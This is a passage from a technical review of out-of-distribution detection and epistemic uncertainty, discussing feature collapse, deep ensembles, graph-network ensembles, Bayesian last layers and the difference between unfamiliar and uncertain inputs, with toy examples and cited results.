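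Balachandran's newsgroup test comes closer to measuring the hidden states. It used RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, fine-tuned on newsgroup posts with the Mac hardware group held out. On the model's final embeddings, the better of two distance scores detected the held-out group with an AUROC of only 0.57, while a linear classifier trained on posts from both the held-out group and the others reached 0.91. The embeddings therefore contained information about the held-out group that the distance scores did not use. As with images, individual posts could still have collapsed onto similar groups, such as one about PC hardware.

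Even deciding what counts as OOD is harder for a large language model that answers open-ended questions, because its training text covers a huge range of subjects and outsiders often can't access it. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may perform poorly on parts of its own training data, so an input close to that data won't necessarily get a reliable answer. Its method instead collects hidden states from high-quality answers, computes the Mahalanobis distance of each new token's hidden state from them, and averages the distances over the response.

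*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also builds its reference set from correct answers. It compares the features of every generated token with those of tokens from correct and incorrect answers. In both methods, a large distance means the model's internal state is unlike its state when it answers well. That may help predict errors, but it doesn't test whether the input was unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* (2026) likewise distinguishes detecting unfamiliar text from detecting prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

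*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) bounds a model's epistemic uncertainty by the distance between its last hidden state and that of an ideal model. The ideal model has the same weights and differs only in its prompt, so the distance reflects what a better prompt could bring out and doesn't capture what the weights never learned.

Uncertainty can also come from an incomplete question. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) separate out the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, as when someone asks "Who won the race?" without naming the race. When they removed key information from passages, this part detected the incomplete inputs with an AUROC of 0.78, while the epistemic part, measured by disagreement between fine-tuned versions of a model, reached only 0.52. An incomplete prompt can thus make the answer uncertain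 without being unfamiliar in the sense that matters for feature collapse.

None of these studies demonstrates feature collapse in a large language model. Demonstrating it would require a defined set of familiar inputs, a set of unfamiliar ones, and evidence that their hidden states overlap so closely that even a flexible classifier can't separate them. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for keeping much more information about its input than training it to choose among ten classes does. This could make collapse less common than in image classifiers, but we can't determine whether it does from a poor distance score.

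## Whether ensembles and Bayesian networks avoid the problem

Separately trained networks learn their own features, so an ensemble may detect an unfamiliar input that none of its members can detect alone. Suppose one member gives an image of a house number the features of a truck and another gives it the features of a cat. Feature collapse is complete in both, and they predict different classes with high confidence. The mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member, which measures this disagreement, is then high.

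If both members map the house number to the features of a truck, their predictions agree, and the mutual information is as low as it is for a real truck. An ensemble therefore helps only if its members make different errors.

### What makes members differ

The members of a standard deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The toy problem in which the label depends on x₁ but not on x₂ shows that these differences may not be enough to make the members disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

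Logistic regression has a single best set of weights for a given training set, so every ensemble member reaches the same weights from any initialization. With 50,000 examples, chance correlations might make the fitted weight on x₂ 0.01. All members would then give the input (1, 1000) the same score of 12, and the mutual information would be zero. If each member trained on its own random resample of the data, the weight would vary by about 0.01 between members and the score by about 10, so some members could confidently predict opposite classes.

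Random starting weights do matter when the training data leave some weights undetermined. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calculates the effect for linear models with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent on squared error never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all training inputs. Across members, the prediction at x therefore has the variance

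α²‖Px‖²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x perpendicular to every training input.

The same thing happens in a linear version of the toy problem if x₂ is 0 in all the training examples. At (1, 1000), the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 100 if α is 0.1, but only 0.1 if α is 0.0001. The disagreement differs by a factor of a thousand, even though the training data contain no information about the effect of x₂ in either case. Weight decay would remove even this disagreement, because it shrinks every member's weight on x₂ towards zero.

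### Agreement on the two moons

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that ensemble members extrapolate alike on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. They left out weight decay so that the members would differ more, but every member still separated the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line. The ensemble was uncertain only along that line and confident everywhere else, including far from any data, where a Gaussian process or DUQ is uncertain.

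They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Mutual information can't exceed this entropy, so wherever the entropy was close to zero, mutual information must have been too. Using mutual information instead would therefore not have identified the empty regions.

The same researchers found that ensembles work much better on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.906 for one network to 0.941 for ten, but only to 0.942 for fifteen. The researchers suspect that networks can fit complex training data in more varied ways. This is plausible, though the two experiments also used very different networks.

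### Graph networks that hardly disagree

Recent evidence that ensemble members can barely differ comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected data such as road networks and molecules. These networks usually work by message passing, in which each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five message-passing networks on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times.

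The table compares the negative log-likelihood of a single network with that of an ensemble. This loss is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. The last column converts the difference into the extra likelihood the ensemble assigns to a typical test answer.

| Dataset | Task | One network | Five networks | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
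| Tolokers2 | Classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV | Classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| QM9 (5% sample) | Regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3% |
| Artnetviews | Regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 4% |
| Chameleon | Regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13% |
| PEMS (road traffic) | Regression | 2.51 | 2.39 | 13% |

In earlier studies, mostly of images, ensembles gained about 20%. Better uncertainty estimates also explain little of the gains on graphs. On QM9 and Artnetviews, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance reported by one randomly chosen member. The combination did almost as well as the full ensemble. Averaging helped mainly by making the predictions slightly more accurate.

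The failure was clearest on PEMS, where the task is to fill in missing traffic speeds. A trivial model that predicted the same Gaussian distribution everywhere had a loss of 1.37, better than the ensemble's 2.39. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, with occasional spikes at the very places where it had training data. A Bayesian graph network had a loss of 1.32 and a Gaussian process 0.98, so useful uncertainty estimates were possible on this dataset.

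The ensemble's members didn't disagree much more on unfamiliar data. Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with tightly connected ones. On Artnetviews, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

Vieira and colleagues report that the mutual information on the classification tasks rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Such low disagreement is not a fault in itself on familiar inputs, because ensemble members should agree on inputs they have all learned to classify. The results on PEMS and under the shift are better evidence of a problem.

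Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to message passing, which makes the predictions at neighbouring nodes similar. They define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences across all connections. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, the total variance between members is at most

(ρ − E_min)/λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average energy of the members' predictions, and E_min is the lowest energy any fit to the labels can have. λ is smaller when unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

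For example, take three nodes in a row, with labels of 0 and 2 at the ends. If a member predicts 1 + e in the middle, the energy is (1 + e)² + (1 − e)² = 2 + 2e². If the average energy is at most 2.02, the average of e² is at most 0.01, so the members' predictions differ by about 0.1. In a chain of ten unlabelled nodes attached to one labelled node, λ is 0.022 instead of 2, and the same spare energy allows about 90 times as much total variance.

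When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, so the members had reached similar predictions with different weights. The study did not measure features, so it does not demonstrate feature collapse, but it shows that a bias built into the architecture can make members agree even when their training starts from different weights.

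### Wider networks and larger groups

Averaging predictions within groups of networks can also hide disagreement, which keeping the individual predictions would preserve. Suppose two groups each contain one network that predicts (0.99, 0.01) and another that predicts (0.01, 0.99). Each group's average is (0.5, 0.5), so the disagreement between groups, measured by mutual information, is zero. Within each group, and among all four networks, it is 0.637 nats. Kirsch writes the disagreement among all members as the sum of the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them.

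Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like one of these groups, because its layers average over many internal units. He trained ensembles of ten networks to classify digits, each with two hidden layers, and varied their width. As the networks became wider, mutual information fell on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of clothing still improved slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked decline in detection for networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10, so a fall in mutual information alone does not determine how well an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs.

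Kirsch looked for hidden diversity in one wide network by searching for ten sub-networks that each classified the training digits well but differed from one another as much as possible. The mutual information of these sub-networks nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. This is weak evidence that the wide network had been acting as an ensemble, because the search selected for differences. The entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

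Kirsch also draws a connection, which he calls speculative, to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all starting weights lead to the same final predictor. That holds only if the networks start with outputs close to zero. In this limit, a network behaves during training as if it were linear in its weights, so away from the data, ensemble members can keep part of their random starting functions, as in Young's formula.

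### The most an ensemble can express

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derive limits on the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction. For M equally weighted members with predictions p_m, the entropy H satisfies

A ≤ H ≤ A + log M, with A = −E[maxₘ log p_m(y|x)].

The expectation is over labels drawn from the averaged prediction. The mutual information is also at most log M, because learning the label can't remove more uncertainty about which member made the prediction than there was to begin with.

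With five members, the mutual information can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. The ensemble reaches this limit when all five members confidently choose different classes, and an even stranger image can't score higher. The mutual information also can't exceed log K for K classes, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, adding members beyond ten doesn't raise the limit.

This ceiling does little to explain why ensembles miss unfamiliar inputs. On the two moons, the disagreement was close to zero, so a higher ceiling would not have helped. The ceiling matters more for distinguishing a moderately unfamiliar image from an extremely unfamiliar one.

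Aldomà and colleagues also tested five networks on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. Mutual information rose with the average entropy of the members' own predictions, although the two are supposed to measure separate kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, mutual information was the worst score for choosing which images to remove.

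That test also penalises mistakes on familiar images, which are often due to ambiguity. Mutual information does better when the task is only to detect unfamiliar images. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues with five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 97.2 on SVHN, compared with 97.7 for the entropy of the averaged prediction. On Tiny ImageNet it was slightly ahead, with 90.9 compared with 90.1.

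### A Bayesian last layer

Keeping a distribution over the weights of every layer is expensive in a large network. A cheaper Bayesian method fixes the feature extractor and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If the weights for one class follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the class score has

mean = μᵀz and variance = zᵀΣz.

The Bayesian layer's prediction and uncertainty depend on the input only through the features z. If the feature extractor gives a house number and a truck the same features, the layer gives both the same prediction and the same uncertainty.

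The next table applies this to the toy problem with feature extractors that keep different amounts of information. It gives the predicted probability of the positive class at (1, 1000), averaged over the uncertain weights. The weight on x₁ is 2. The estimated weight on x₂ is 0, with a standard error of 0.01 after 50,000 examples. The extra feature max(0, x₂ − 10) is always zero in training, so its weight keeps the prior standard deviation of 1.

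| Features | 50,000 examples | 5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| x₁, x₂, max(0, x₂ − 10) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian layer can't recover x₂ if f drops it. If f keeps x₂, the layer's uncertainty is suitably high at first, but it disappears as familiar data gradually determine the weight. The uncertainty persists only for the feature that never varied in training.

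Li and colleagues observed this loss of uncertainty in practice. They classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using a Bayesian linear layer on top of features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They estimated the uncertainty in the layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best weights. As the training set grew, the distribution over weights narrowed and detection of OOD inputs got worse, approaching the performance of the same layer with a single fixed set of weights.

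The feature extractor stayed the same throughout, so feature collapse can't explain the decline. The choice of score may be part of the explanation, because Li and colleagues plotted the largest averaged class probability, which depends on both the variance and the predicted class. In the table's middle row, more data eventually shrink the variance by about the same factor for every input, so a detector that used variance alone would still rank the inputs in nearly the same order.

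### Whether unfamiliar means uncertain

Given these failures, epistemic uncertainty may not be the right quantity for detecting OOD inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues use feature distance or density as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because a new input stops looking unfamiliar once it is added to the training set. This proxy requires features that stay sensitive to changes in the input.

An input's distance from the reference set can fall without the model learning anything about the input's label. If we add an unlabelled photograph to the reference set of a nearest-neighbour detector, the photograph's distance drops to zero, although the classifier has gained no information about its label. The distance measures whether the features are familiar, which often goes together with having information about the label but doesn't require it.

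Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, which is about which familiar label is correct, differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is about where the input came from. They say that with unlimited familiar data, a model would become certain of its weights, but OOD inputs would still exist.

High epistemic uncertainty and being out of distribution (OOD) are different properties. A classifier that gave the exact label probabilities for every possible image would have no epistemic uncertainty, but a photograph from another dataset would still be OOD. Conversely, a hairless cat may belong to the training distribution but be so rare that the classifier has learned almost nothing about it. The two properties can still coincide often enough for one to help detect the other, as the AUROC of 97.2 on SVHN shows.

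The claim about unlimited data is more doubtful. Young gives a counterexample with two regions, X = 0 and X = 1, and a hidden fair coin flip J. All the training data come from X = 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to J. At X = 1, the label equals J. No amount of data from X = 0 reveals J, so the epistemic uncertainty at X = 1 stays at log 2 (0.693 nats) until one label from X = 1 is observed, which reduces it to zero.

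This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data removes, if the added data come from the same source. It fits Mukhoti and colleagues' definition, which is based on what happens once x itself is added to the training set. It also limits Li and colleagues' argument, because whether a model becomes certain depends on which possibilities it allows. In the table of Bayesian last layers, familiar data eventually determine the weight on x₂ but never the weight on max(0, x₂ − 10).

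When few training examples come from the other region, epistemic uncertainty there can fall slowly. In a noisy version of Young's example, the label at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time, and the epistemic uncertainty there is 0.368 nats. If one training example in a million comes from X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least 0.092 nats remain after 780,000 examples. Familiar data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In a Gaussian process example that Young constructed, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points grew from 2 to 32.

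An ensemble can miss almost all of this uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy problem, with J varying between examples so that the best prediction at X = 1 was 50:50. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats over training, while the true value stayed at 0.368, because the members had all learned to predict 50:50 at X = 1. That prediction has high entropy, so a user would still get a warning, but the decomposition would wrongly attribute the uncertainty to noise. A distance score would flag X = 1 however long training lasted.

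Aldomà and colleagues propose treating unfamiliarity as a third quantity, domain uncertainty, based on the density p(x|D) of the input given the training data D. Multiplying this density by the label probability gives a joint distribution over inputs and labels. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, adding the true density improved the selection of images considerably, but that density wouldn't be available to a deployed system. Aldomà and colleagues also acknowledge that the joint distribution doesn't separate the sources of uncertainty. For example, an ordinary but ambiguous image with a relative density of 1 and a label probability of 0.5 gets the same product, 0.5, as an unusual but clear image with a relative density of 0.5 and a label probability of 1.

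Distance from the data can also be a misleading measure of uncertainty when the form of the function is known. Suppose we know that a function has the form x + a sin(πx), but not the value of a, and we observe it at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sine term is zero at every whole number, so these observations give no information about a. We still know that the function equals 1,000 at x = 1,000, but we don't know its value at 1.5, which lies in the middle of the data. A distance score would wrongly rate the prediction at 1,000 as the more uncertain of the two.

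*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal for a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answer to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles were confidently wrong on those queries, and distance scores rated the same queries as the most uncertain. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model can certify which answers its data leave undetermined only if it commits to a hypothesis within an exact class.

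That certificate is reliable only if the class contains the true function. If the true function in the simple example also contained a term that began at x = 100, the model would still be certain of its answer at x = 1,000 but wrong, and nobody could detect the mistake from the four observations.

The choice of hypotheses also explains why van Amersfoort and colleagues would flag an extreme medical measurement but not an extreme temperature on a distant planet. We would allow for an effect that begins outside the normal range only in the medical case, and data from ordinary patients could not rule it out, however many there were. Nobody can list the relevant hypotheses this explicitly for photographs, so much of the choice is implicit in the architecture, the prior and the learned features.
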